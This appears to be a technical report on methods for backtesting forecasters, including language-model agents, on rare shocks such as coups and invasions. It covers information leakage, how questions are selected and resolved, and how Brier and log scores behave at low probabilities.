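A search engine ranks old pages with its current system, so the order of the results may reflect later events even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020. The first result was misdated, and the second discussed how the Electoral College works, which became relevant to that query only after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only with the COVID-19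 pandemic.

A backtest of Hamas's October 7, 2023 attack on Israel would run the same risk. If a search for "October 7" limited to earlier years ranked articles about the Gaza border first, a model could infer where to expect trouble without reading anything written after the attack.

This kind of leak is hard to prove, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2019 for comparison. Paleka and colleagues call their ranking examples strong hypotheses. They doubt that filters can fix the problem and suggest using simple keyword search or a search tool that relies on an older language model. Either may find much less of the useful evidence.

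### Questions that could resolve in only one way

Testers can grade only questions that have resolved, and this selection can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the correct answer. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet rule out a discovery before 2040.

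A real question can reveal its answer in the same way. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. If a tester already has an answer to grade against in 2025, the Queen must have died. A model that identifies the question as part of a 2025 backtest can answer "no" without any information about her health.

Paleka and colleagues looked for such cases in earlier datasets. In a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues, which covered questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8 percent of the questions had resolved early and so needed no forecasting. One question in the set was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 dataset of questions that resolved by August 2024, at least 10 percent were trivial for the same reason.

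The share could be much higher in a test on shocks, because people often ask whether a war or coup will happen before some deadline, and these questions usually resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose a platform opened 100 questions in 2024, each about whether a certain country would have a coup before 2030, and four of the countries had one by 2026. A tester who collected the resolved questions in 2026 would get only those four, all with the answer yes, and a model could do well on them just by giving every question a high probability.

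The remedy is to keep a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed every possible answer. For a question with a deadline, this means waiting until the deadline has passed, even if the event happened years earlier. The rule reduces the number of usable questions, especially long-range ones.

### Questions written from the news

To get more questions, some researchers have a language model write them from news reports. The model might take an article from November 2024 and write a question that someone could supposedly have asked in October. But reporters mostly cover things that happened and seldom write about a week without a coup, so too many of the questions based on their articles are about events that took place.

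Questions can also be so specific that they suggest the answer. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset that Dai and colleagues built from daily news, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Detroit's Omira Street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this without having read the news report, so the detail alone suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgment subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts in the questions to get over 80 percent of the yes-or-no answers right.

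Dai and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding slightly altered questions that resolve the opposite way. This adds more questions whose answer is no, but an altered question, such as one about a trash can one street over, is just as artificial.

News outlets also publish less about something after it ends. If a company closed early in 2025, a program that writes questions from later articles is unlikely to ask about the company's revenue in summer 2025. That would have been a fair question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

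Work on OpenForesight, another set of questions written from news, revealed two further problems. The first is that a question can contain its own answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, report that over 40 percent of the questions selected for the set did so before its creators edited them. The second is that an article may mention an event weeks after it became public, so a question dated by the article can concern something already known. For the test set in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the researchers had a model with a search tool look for the earliest date on which each question could have resolved. On average across news sources, that date was within a month of the original date for about 70 percent of the questions.

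Wang and colleagues look for pending events in calendars and news published before the forecast date, so that they don't start from outcomes. They then use a fixed rule to set any threshold. One of their questions, posed as of July 1, 2026, was whether UK economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6 percent first published for the previous quarter. But they acknowledge that some questions in their first set of 287 were written with the outcomes visible. The agent that wrote the 15 geopolitics questions searched the open web, while the agents working on politics and economics could use only earlier sources. Calendars also help less with shocks such as coups, which aren't scheduled.

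### Archives that stop at the forecast date

The most direct way to prevent leaks through search is to save web pages before the outcome occurs and let the model search only those. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, has produced three editions of a test that works this way. In the first, *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) gave each of several hundred resolved questions its own collection of tens of thousands of pages. They report results comparable to those of models that forecast open questions with the live internet.

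*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. About 11 percent concern international security and diplomacy, and the largest group concerns regulation and policy. The researchers stored an average of about 10,100 pages per question and removed questions whose answers people could have known before the question was asked. An agent typically sees 50 to 300 search excerpts and reads 5 to 20 pages in full before giving its probability.

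Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single agent, with a Brier score of 0.131, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143 and GPT-5.4 at 0.151. A system that FutureSearch built from several techniques, including averaging repeated runs, reached 0.119 on a slightly smaller set. Experienced human forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Many involved misjudging leaders' incentives or whether they would carry out their stated plans. When a Nigerian lecturers' union threatened an indefinite strike, Opus 4.6 treated the threat as a commitment and put the chance of a new strike at 72 percent. FutureSearch's system gave 30 percent, and the two sides reached an agreement instead. An error like this would matter in forecasting an invasion, where an analyst has to judge whether a threat is a bluff.

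A stored archive doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cutoff of January 2026, after the questions had resolved, and Liptay and colleagues write that it appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. In the version on FutureSearch's site, they say that they verified the leakage and cannot evaluate the model on BTF-2. The test therefore became unusable for one leading model within months of its questions resolving.

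FutureSearch has since built BTF-3, with 2,386 questions dated April and May 2026. Its results page says that several checks on Claude Opus 5, whose training cutoff is May 2026, found no sign that the model had learned the outcomes in training. The company can't rule out that more recent training data about that spring's news helped the model search better.

The search tool, RetroSearch, first sends the agent's query to a live search service and then removes every page it doesn't have in storage. The agent reads only old text, but today's search rankings determine which old pages come up. After an invasion, a live search for the country would return mostly new articles, which RetroSearch would remove, so an unusually short list of results might be a clue that the invasion had happened.

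An archive that includes news from after the question period begins can also reveal the outcome. The question about the Nigerian strike covered October 15 to December 31, 2025, but the agent's research included news from October 21. The outcome was still open then, so the later news did not reveal it. But if the question had been about a coup that took place on October 17, the same archive would have contained the answer.

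Wang and colleagues try to prevent the ranking leak. Their archive holds about 20 million English-language news pages captured before July 1, 2026, plus old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles, and its search tool ranks them using only statistics from those texts. Agents can also search the live web, but another model first reviews each page and withholds any that contain later information or whose timing is unclear. This reviewer is given neither the question nor the answer. The filter in the replay test Agentic Time Machine is given the answer, and it once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had turned out to be right.

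Agents that used only the reviewed web pages scored 0.9 points higher on average than agents that used only the archive, on an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50. Any leaks the reviewer missed therefore raised scores by roughly 0.9 points at most, unless the web pages were otherwise less useful than the archive. On geopolitics, searching either source slightly lowered the average score. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of open conflicts consists largely of commentary and competing predictions, but 15 questions are too few to settle the matter.

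Limiting search to articles published before the outcome doesn't correct a bias in which questions are asked. Agents in *FutureSim* (2026) read only articles published up to the current day of the simulation, but its 330 questions come from news articles, so too many of them may still be about things that happened.

Tao and colleagues store search results, not just pages, every two days while each question is open. This preserves both the text and the order in which the search service returned it, so they can later replay the same results to any model. But someone must pose the question before the outcome is known, so the method can't be used for earlier shocks.

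### Replaying prediction markets

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from Polymarket and its evidence from a Reddit archive of about 220,000 posts and 18 million comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The forecast date for each question is one day before its market closed or January 31, 2026, whichever came first. The database returns only posts and comments written before that date, whatever the agent requests. The agent can search posts by meaning, open the comments beneath them and look up what else an author wrote.

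They tested nine fairly small open models with and without the archive, and access to it improved the Brier scores of eight. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, with its score falling 23 percent, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive helped most in sports, awards and trading, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts. It made forecasts about entertainment worse. Most of those questions were about whether a certain song would top the charts, and nearly all resolved as no. Without the archive, the models' forecasts stayed near the base rate, but with it, the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence. Rumors of a coup could mislead a model in the same way.

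The selection of markets is a more serious problem for anyone interested in shocks. To make sure the archive contained relevant evidence, Ye and colleagues had a language model check whether posts from before each market closed supported the side that eventually won, and they kept only markets with strong support. The outcome therefore helped decide which questions entered the test. If Reddit users expected peace, the market could pass the check if peace held but would probably fail if an invasion followed. As a result, the test tends to exclude surprises and probably exaggerates how much searching helps in general.

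The researchers also balanced the answers. The answer was no for 83 percent of the resolved markets they started from, but for only 51 percent of the final set of 216. This stops a model from scoring well by always answering no, but a model with an accurate sense of how rarely such events happen would look too cautious.

### A clean backtest of a surprise invasion

Suppose country A invaded country B on March 10, 2026, surprising most observers, and a tester wants to know what probability a model would have given the invasion on February 1. The model's training must have ended before February, preferably a few months before.

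The questions should come from a list that someone could have drawn up on February 1, such as all pairs of neighboring countries with a territorial dispute. For each pair, the question is whether one country's army will invade the other by July 31. Pairs with no invasion stay in the test, and the tester waits until the deadline has passed for all of them. A question about troops crossing a particular river in March would repeat the mistake of Omira Street. The forecast date must also be the same for every pair. If the tester counted back 30 days from the invasion for A and B, to February 8, but used February 1 for everyone else, the different date would single out the pair that had an invasion.

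The archive must contain nothing added after February 1 and should cover all the pairs equally thoroughly. Collecting pages separately for each question, as FutureSearch does, works only if someone thought to ask about A and B in January. A general news archive like the one Wang and colleagues use doesn't require that foresight, but it contains only English-language pages and may have little on a border dispute between two small countries. Whichever archive the tester uses, the search tool should rank pages without using any information from after February 1.

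Adding pages from today's web would bring back the problem of filtering. Editors will have updated many pages about A and B since the invasion and far fewer about the quiet pairs, so a filter would remove the most evidence about A and B, the case of greatest interest. Paleka and colleagues point out that filtering can also make a model's forecasts look better than they are. If an article originally argued that war was unlikely and its editors later added news of the invasion, the filter removes the whole article, including the misleading argument that forecasters read at the time.

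The tester could also repeat the forecast for several earlier dates. If the model already gave A and B a high probability a year ahead, before any troops had moved or relations had worsened, leakage would be a more likely explanation than insight.

A tester could prepare for future invasions by recording search results for a fixed list of country pairs as events unfold. Tao and colleagues spent about $130 on search requests to record results 614 times, each time for one question on four services. At that rate, recording results for fifty pairs every two days for a year would cost about $1,900. The tester would still have to wait for an invasion, as in a live test, but could then use the saved results to test any model whose training had ended before the forecast date, including models that nobody had thought to test at the time.

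## Where questions about shocks come from and why few resolve yes

People write most forecasting questions because they find a topic interesting, uncertain and easy to settle, and rare shocks often lack at least one of these qualities. Few testers list country pairs before anything has happened. Question sets therefore tend to include either very few questions about shocks or many that nearly all resolve no.

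### From idea to resolution

In *From 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2023, will ACLED record 10,000* (2023), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether battles in Yemen would kill at least 10,000 people that year. The rules named ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which records political violence and protests worldwide, as the source for the answer and listed the filters to select on its website. The question opened on January 5, 2023, and drew 416 forecasts from 50 people. It resolved on January 16, 2024, so it took about a year to produce one outcome.

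Whoever writes a question chooses its threshold and deadline, and either can determine the answer. The RAND Forecasting Initiative also asked whether conflict would kill 1,000 or more people in Israel, Gaza and the West Bank by July 31, 2023. ACLED had counted 139 deaths there in the year to July 2022. The crowd's final forecast was 0 percent, and the question resolved no. About ten weeks after the deadline, Hamas attacked Israel and more than 1,000 people died in one day, so the question would have resolved yes if its deadline had been three months later.

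### How each source skews the sample

Prediction markets reflect what their users like to bet on. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench's question bank by topic, which shows how much the sources differ:

| Source | All questions | Politics and governance | Security and defense | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (real money) | 914 | 188 | 12 | 468 |
| Manifold (play money) | 372 | 16 | 9 | 65 |
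| Metaculus (no betting) | 722 | 128 | 109 | 18 |
| ACLED (database) | 3,220 | 0 | 3,220 | 0 |

Half of the Polymarket questions concern sports, and about 1 percent concern security. Karger and colleagues also prefer heavily traded markets, because those questions tend to be better written. This preference makes sense for a general test, but a market on a coup in a small country may attract too few traders to qualify.

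Tournament organizers choose their topics more deliberately, but they often avoid questions with extreme probabilities, as IARPA did in its tournaments. They also favor events with a scheduled date. Recent questions in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive include China's economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 and its youth unemployment rate. In August 2026, the live test *Futurex Online* included questions about a company's quarterly revenue and whether Armand Duplantis would clear 6.20 meters in the pole vault. Such questions resolve on time and in large numbers, but they leave out shocks such as coups, which have no scheduled date.

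Databases let a tester ask the same question about every country or every stock. ForecastBench's questions from economic databases mostly ask whether a price or an interest rate will be higher on a later date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that 58 percent of all the benchmark's questions on stock prices and 42 percent of those from FRED, a US economic database, resolved yes. That balance is good for scoring, but the templates ignore the size of a change, so a question resolves no whether a share price falls by a cent or by half.

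Language models can now write questions in bulk. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. An agent with web search proposed up to seven rough questions per text, and a second agent added precise rules, producing 14,073 questions. Other agents graded each question on its quality, its clarity and whether an agent could settle it. After the researchers removed duplicates and any question without the top grade on all three, 1,499 remained, or about one in nine.

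The system wrote the questions between September 27 and October 2, 2025, about events from mid-October to the end of December, so hindsight could not distort them. Human forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted about 75 percent, called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting and judged 8 percent flawed.

Of the 1,499 questions, 29.1 percent resolved yes, close to the 30 percent or so on Metaculus. This is partly by design, since Bosse and colleagues list a "non-extreme base rate" among the qualities they want. They had planned to discard questions that a quick forecast put below 2 percent or above 98 percent, but kept them because there were so few. The set includes some possible shocks, such as a NATO member shooting down a crewed Russian military aircraft over its own territory. But a system that looks for uncertain questions in recent news will seldom generate one about a coup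 in a country that has been quiet for years.

### The arithmetic of scarcity

Suppose a tester asks whether each of 200 countries will have a successful coup in the coming year, and the true risk averages 2 percent. On average, 4 of the answers will be yes (200 × 0.02) and 196 will be no. If the countries all have the same risk and are independent, the number of yes answers will fall between one and eight in about 96 percent of years. At that rate, collecting 50 yes answers would take more than twelve years.

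Bosse and colleagues' questions produced 436 yes answers in less than three months, while the same number of coup questions would have produced about 30 over a full year. The scarcity of yes answers is one reason *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds, which can supply as many tail questions (those with a true probability of 5 percent or less) as needed.

### The shrinking test window

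In 2025 Paleka and colleagues found that the window for backtests, which runs from a model's training cutoff to the day of the test, was shrinking. This was because developers were training on text from closer to each model's release date and replacing models sooner.

If four coups succeed worldwide each year, a tester working in early December 2026 would have about twelve to use with the GPT-4o version whose cutoff is October 2023, about 37 months earlier. With Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026, the tester would have about six months of events, including about two coups. Excluding the first three months after that cutoff as a precaution would leave about one.

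The tester also has to use questions that run for six months or less, because no twelve-month question asked after May 2026 can reach its deadline by December. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. That matters for shocks, because a government may want to know a year ahead which countries are fragile, and a 30-day test mostly measures whether the forecaster notices a crisis that has already begun.

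Murphy's test of a forecasting agent needed questions dated after his models' cutoffs but early enough for many to have resolved, so he used questions from October 26 and November 9, 2025. ForecastBench's database questions have eight forecast horizons, from 7 days to ten years, but only the 7-, 30- and 90-day results were available. Liptay and colleagues report that the 299 questions in the first edition of their test, from early 2025, already predate most leading models' cutoffs. Paleka and colleagues note that backtesting may become impossible if developers start updating models continuously.

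### Ten times the recent level of violence

ForecastBench has a question template that looks designed for shocks. Half of its original question bank, 3,220 of 6,435 questions, came from ACLED, and these questions take one of two forms. The milder form asks whether a country will have more events of a given type, such as battles or protests, than its recent average. The other asks whether the number will be more than ten times as high:

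Events in the 30 days before the resolution date > 10 × (1 + average events per 30 days over the 360 days before the forecast)

The added 1 keeps the threshold above zero in countries with no recent events. In one of Murphy's examples, Finland has an average of zero deaths, so the question would resolve yes if more than ten people died there in political violence within 30 days. In a country with an average of 300 deaths, the threshold would be 3,010.

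Murphy's sample included 20 questions of each form. Five of the questions about any increase resolved yes, but none of the tenfold ones did on any resolution date that had passed. Across all ForecastBench questions, he puts the share of yes answers at 0.23 for any increase and 0.00 for a tenfold one. The 0.00 is rounded, so a large set could still contain a few yes answers. The sample of 20 is even less conclusive, since a true rate of 14 percent would still produce no yes answers about one time in twenty. Still, Murphy considers a forecast of zero nearly optimal for the tenfold questions. Without any yes answers, they can test whether a model knows that such surges are rare, but not whether it can tell where one is more likely.

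Some shocks would pass the threshold. ACLED counted 139 deaths in Israel, Gaza and the West Bank in the year to July 2022, or about 11 per 30 days, which gives a threshold of about 124. The war that began in October 2023 far exceeded that.

Many other shocks would not produce a yes. A coup can replace a government without adding any deaths, and a sovereign default isn't political violence. Because the threshold rises with past violence, one terrorist attack in a peaceful country could produce a yes when a doubling of violence in an already deadly war might not. The sampled questions also covered places where political violence is very unlikely, such as Antarctica.

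The 30-day window also causes problems because it ends when the question resolves. When the model answers a 7-day question, 23 of the 30 days are already over. The 30-day question covers the first month after the forecast and the 90-day question covers the third, so neither would cover a short war in the second month.

### Who decides what happened

For database questions, the answer depends on the people who code the events. ACLED has a team of about 200. *LEMONADE* (2025), which presents a dataset built on their work, reports that a review of 1,265 events found errors in fewer than 1 percent of individual labels.

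Late reports are a bigger problem. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) compares versions of the African data downloaded on different dates. For the week of June 17, 2024, the June 30 version contained 445 events and the December version contained 870. A tester who settled a question at the end of June would compare a half-complete week with an average from older, more complete months, which pushes the answer toward no. ForecastBench uses the latest data, so its answers can change as reports arrive. Delays are longer in parts of Central and West Africa, where a test on coups would need good data.

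Some gaps last longer, such as when ACLED lost access for several months to a source that had supplied about 18 percent of its data on Cameroon. Revisions can also lower a count. Corrections reduced the number of armed clashes recorded in Brazil, according to ACLED's *Data update*.

When no database records the outcome of a question, testers increasingly rely on language models to look it up. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A human expert then checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. One yes and one no should have been reversed, and two questions should have been annulled because the required data did not exist. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 9.8 percent. They also estimate that about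 4 percent of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8 percent historically on Metaculus. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1 to 5 percent for an earlier system that used the search service Perplexity.

Such error rates are tolerable when 30 percent of answers are yes, but with rare events, a few false alarms can make up a large share of the recorded positives. Suppose 1,000 coup questions include 20 real coups, and the resolver wrongly records a coup in 1 percent of the remaining cases. That adds about ten false coups, so about a third of the recorded coups are false. The 1 percent is illustrative, based on one such error in Bosse and colleagues' 100 checks. Wrong labels also distort the scores, most of all the log score.

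The error rate probably depends on how prominent the event is. Bosse and colleagues point out that everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. That reasoning fails for obscure events. Their Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because a lack of news about additions did not prove there were none. A failed coup in a country with little press coverage could cause the same mistake.

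Traders on real-money markets also dispute what questions mean. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. Suppose soldiers detain a president on June 28, a market on a coup closes on June 30, and loyal troops free him on July 3. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule the coup failed, but a trader could reasonably argue that the president had lost power when the market closed. Since ForecastBench scores resolved market questions by the platform's own decision, a mistaken settlement on Polymarket becomes a wrong answer in the benchmark. A tester can exclude disputed questions, but for shocks these may include many of the events that came close to a yes.

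### Shocks that never enter the sample

If nobody asks about a shock in advance, it doesn't affect anyone's score. A model that would have given it a 0.1 percent chance looks no worse than one that would have given it 10 percent.

Other questions appear only once a crisis is visible. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked about deaths from conflict and protests in Libya (*Between 20 June 2025 and 20 October 2025, how many total fatalities*, 2025), and the background text opened with a recent increase in violence. A good answer shows that a forecaster can judge how a known conflict will develop, but not that they could have seen it coming. Question writers can also miss most coups even if they pick the ten countries that look most unstable. If each has a 10 percent risk of a coup that year, they can expect one among the ten. If the world has four, the other three will happen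 in countries they didn't ask about.

Some of the most important events have no recent cases. Karger and colleagues mention the question of whether a nuclear weapon will be used offensively within ten years, which has no well-defined data series. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, so any such question asked since then would have resolved no if its deadline has passed, and the lowest forecast would always have scored best. Testers can't use that record to distinguish a forecaster who correctly saw a small risk from one who saw none. They can examine a forecast's reasoning or its consistency with related forecasts, but they have no recent case of the event to check it against.

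### Remedies and what they give up

The most direct way to avoid selective questions is to ask the same questions about every country every month. Statistical forecasters of conflict already do this. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes monthly forecasts of armed conflict for countries and smaller areas since January 2010. The system in ACLED's *CAST methodology* predicts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians for the next six four-week periods. A language model could answer the same questions, with these systems as a benchmark.

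A fixed set of questions includes the quiet countries and prevents anyone from adding a question after trouble starts, but it doesn't produce more shocks. Asking every month whether each of 200 countries will have a coup gives 2,400 questions a year but still only about four coups, so the share of yes answers is about 0.17 percent, compared with 2 percent for yearly questions. A fixed set also leaves out questions tailored to a situation, such as whether a particular general will accept his dismissal, and kinds of shock that nobody thought of when writing it.

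Wider event definitions produce more yes answers. Only about half of the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data succeeded, so including failed attempts would roughly double the number of positive cases, but the test would no longer measure whether a forecaster can tell which attempts will bring down a government. In ForecastBench's two conflict templates, the share of yes answers rises from about zero for a tenfold increase to 23 percent for any increase, but the wider definition includes events that are hardly shocks, such as a few more protests than usual in Sri Lanka. A threefold or fivefold threshold might be a better compromise, though a tester would first need to check how often countries crossed it in past data.

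Precursors are events that often come before a shock, such as an army mutiny before a coup or a missed payment before a default. They happen more often than shocks, and questions about them resolve sooner. Suppose 10 percent of countries have a mutiny in a given year, and a successful coup follows in 15 percent of those cases. Among 200 countries, the tester would see about 20 mutinies, three of them followed by a coup. The 20 mutinies would give the tester some evidence of how well a model predicts mutinies, but there would be only three coups for testing how well it judges whether a mutiny will lead to one. Neither count would include a coup that began without a mutiny.

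## Scoring low-probability forecasts

Testers rank models by scoring their forecasts against outcomes. When the answer to nearly every question is no, the choice of scoring rule can determine which model ranks first.

### Which scores reward honest probabilities

In the 1970s, statisticians turned proper scoring rules into a general method for judging forecasts, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The standard account is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007). Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. A rule is proper if no report scores better in expectation than *p* = *q*, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse.

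The Brier score is strictly proper because any report other than *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected loss. For the log score, reverse the sign so that lower is better, and look at how the expected loss changes as *p* rises:

Expected log loss = −*q* · log(*p*) − (1 − *q*) · log(1 − *p*), with slope (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at the honest report, *p* = *q*. The log score is therefore strictly proper too.

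Accuracy treats any forecast of 50 percent or more as a yes and counts the correct calls. If the true probability of an event is 1 percent, any forecast below 50 percent will be right 99 percent of the time. Accuracy is a proper scoring rule because a forecaster can't expect a better score by misreporting its belief. It isn't strictly proper, because a forecast of 49 percent does just as well as one of 1 percent.

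The absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, fails even the weak test. For a 1 percent risk, an honest report has an expected error of 0.0198, while a report of zero has an expected error of 0.0100, so a forecaster who wanted the best score would report no risk.

A tester can also make a proper scoring rule improper by rescaling it. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, are generally improper. When the skill score is based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate, so the problem is greatest in small tests.

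### Two verdicts on a 1 percent risk

Suppose a coup has a true probability *q* of 1 percent and a forecast gives it probability *p*. The excess score is the forecast's expected loss minus the expected loss of forecasting *q*. For the Brier score, this is (*p* − *q*)². For the log score, it is *q* · log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) · log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). With base-2 logarithms, the log score is measured in bits, and halving the probability given to what happened adds one bit to the loss.

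| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.103 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 0.00010 | 0.052 |
| 0% | 0.00010 | infinite |

If an event's true probability is 1 percent, a forecast of 5 percent is about 20 times as bad as a forecast of 0.1 percent under the Brier score, but less than twice as bad under the log score. A forecast of 0.01 percent is better than 5 percent under the Brier score and worse under the log score. Because a forecast can be at most one percentage point too low, an underestimate can add no more than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score.

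The rules disagree because they weight decisions differently. Suppose a foreign ministry can evacuate an embassy at a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L* if a coup occurs. It should evacuate when the probability exceeds *C*/*L*. If the true risk is 1 percent, a forecast of 0.1 percent misleads only ministries whose ratio lies between 0.1 and 1 percent, and a forecast of 5 percent misleads only those between 1 and 5 percent. Gneiting and Raftery review Mark Schervish's result that proper scores can be expressed as weighted averages over such ratios. The Brier score weights all ratios from 0 to 1 equally, so the range from 0.1 to 1 percent gets less than a hundredth of the total weight. The log score weights a ratio *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is about 500 at 0.2 percent and only 4 at 50 percent.

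Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and being caught in a coup costs $200 million. The ministry should evacuate at any risk above 0.5 percent. If the true risk is 1 percent, a forecast of 0.1 percent leads it to stay and face an expected loss of $2 million, twice the cost of leaving. A forecast of 5 percent leads it to evacuate, which is the right choice, but the 0.1 percent forecast would still get the better Brier score on average. If a coup would cost only $50 million, the threshold would be 2 percent, and the 5 percent forecast would lead to the wrong choice. A tester should therefore decide what a missed shock costs before choosing a score.

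In the table, the log score penalizes a tenfold overestimate about five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, so it is also less cautious than its reputation suggests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a family of proper scores that lets the tester set this balance by weighting a probability *t* by roughly *t*^−α. Setting α to 0 gives squared error, and for small probabilities the log score is close to α = 1. When α is above 1.5, the score penalizes underestimating by a given factor more than overestimating by the same factor. At α = 2, it penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate. A small shift in the weight keeps the loss finite when a forecaster answers zero. Parulekar and Liu designed the score to judge estimates of how often a language model produces a rare output, and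 they tested it against known probabilities, which are not available for coups.

### What an average hides

Most forecasting tests mix rare events with close calls and report one average. Paleka and colleagues show the effect with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a base rate of 5 percent:

| Average Brier score | Coin flips | Rare events | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers the base rate | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
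| Foresees every rare event | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Improves only on the coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The rarer an event is, the less perfect foresight improves on always forecasting the base rate. On questions with a true probability of 1 percent, it improves the average Brier score by only 0.0099.

The log score gives the two forecasters nearly equal results. If the third forecaster reached 0.15 on the coin flips with well-calibrated forecasts of about 82 and 18 percent, her average log loss over all 100 questions would be 0.49 bits, against 0.50 for the one who foresaw every rare event. The mix of questions still matters, though, and the simplest remedy is to report the rare questions separately, grouped by a base rate that the tester fixed in advance.

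Differences in base rates also make scores from separate tests hard to compare. Anyone can get a Brier score of about 0.02 on coup questions by answering 2 percent every time, but the same score on close elections would be exceptionally good. Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only when forecasters answered exactly the same questions.

### Why an informative forecast can look miscalibrated

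In the conclave example, the forecaster who gave five front-runners 10 percent each was worse calibrated than one who gave all 100 cardinals 1 percent, although she had picked out the eventual pope. Grouping equal forecasts splits her Brier score into parts:

Brier score = variation in outcomes + calibration error − discrimination

0.0085 = 0.0099 + 0.0005 − 0.0019

The variation depends only on the base rate. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened in the group given that forecast. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. Both are zero for the forecaster who always said 1 percent. For the informed forecaster, calibration error adds 0.0005 to the Brier score and discrimination subtracts 0.0019. The log score shows her advantage more clearly. Her loss is 0.046 bits per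 cardinal against 0.081 for the other forecaster, a reduction of 43 percent, while her Brier score is only 14 percent lower.

A forecaster who gives each of five front-runners a 10 percent chance of becoming pope cannot look well calibrated in a single conclave. Either one of the five is elected or none is, so the observed frequency will be 20 percent or zero. Coup forecasts have a milder version of the problem. If 20 countries each have an independent 5 percent risk of a coup, the observed frequency will match the forecast only if exactly one country has a coup, which happens about 38 percent of the time. A tester who ranked models by calibration alone would tend to favor one that gave every country the base rate.

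### How wrong labels reward caution

Both proofs of propriety assume that the recorded answer is correct. Suppose the resolver reverses 1 percent of answers at random. A coup with a true probability of 1 percent then has a 1.98 percent chance of being recorded as a yes, because non-events wrongly recorded as coups outnumber coups wrongly recorded as non-events. The forecast with the best expected score under either rule is therefore 1.98 percent.

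False yes labels do the most damage to forecasters who correctly see very small risks, mainly under the log score. If the true risk is 0.1 percent, the chance of a recorded yes is about 1.1 percent. A forecaster who reports 0.1 percent then loses only 0.0001 in expected Brier score, but her expected log-score loss is 0.024 bits, more than the loss from the tenfold underestimate in the earlier example. Compared with a rival who always answers 2 percent, she gains about 0.028 bits whenever the answer is no. She loses 4.3 bits to the rival on one coup recorded in error, which cancels her gains from about 156 country-years without a recorded coup.

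Paleka and colleagues prove that avoiding extreme probabilities pays even when few questions have extreme answers. They assume true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent and an error rate of η. A forecaster then improves her expected log score by replacing every forecast below a limit *t* with *t*, and every forecast above 1 − *t* with 1 − *t*. The best limit is

*t* = 2η / (1 + 2η)

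The limit is about 2 percent if 1 percent of the answers are wrong, and about 9 percent if 5 percent are wrong. A 9 percent limit would erase every distinction a coup forecaster normally makes. The gain is small when the true probabilities are spread evenly, as here (0.005 with natural logarithms at a 5 percent error rate), but errors matter more when most true probabilities are near zero.

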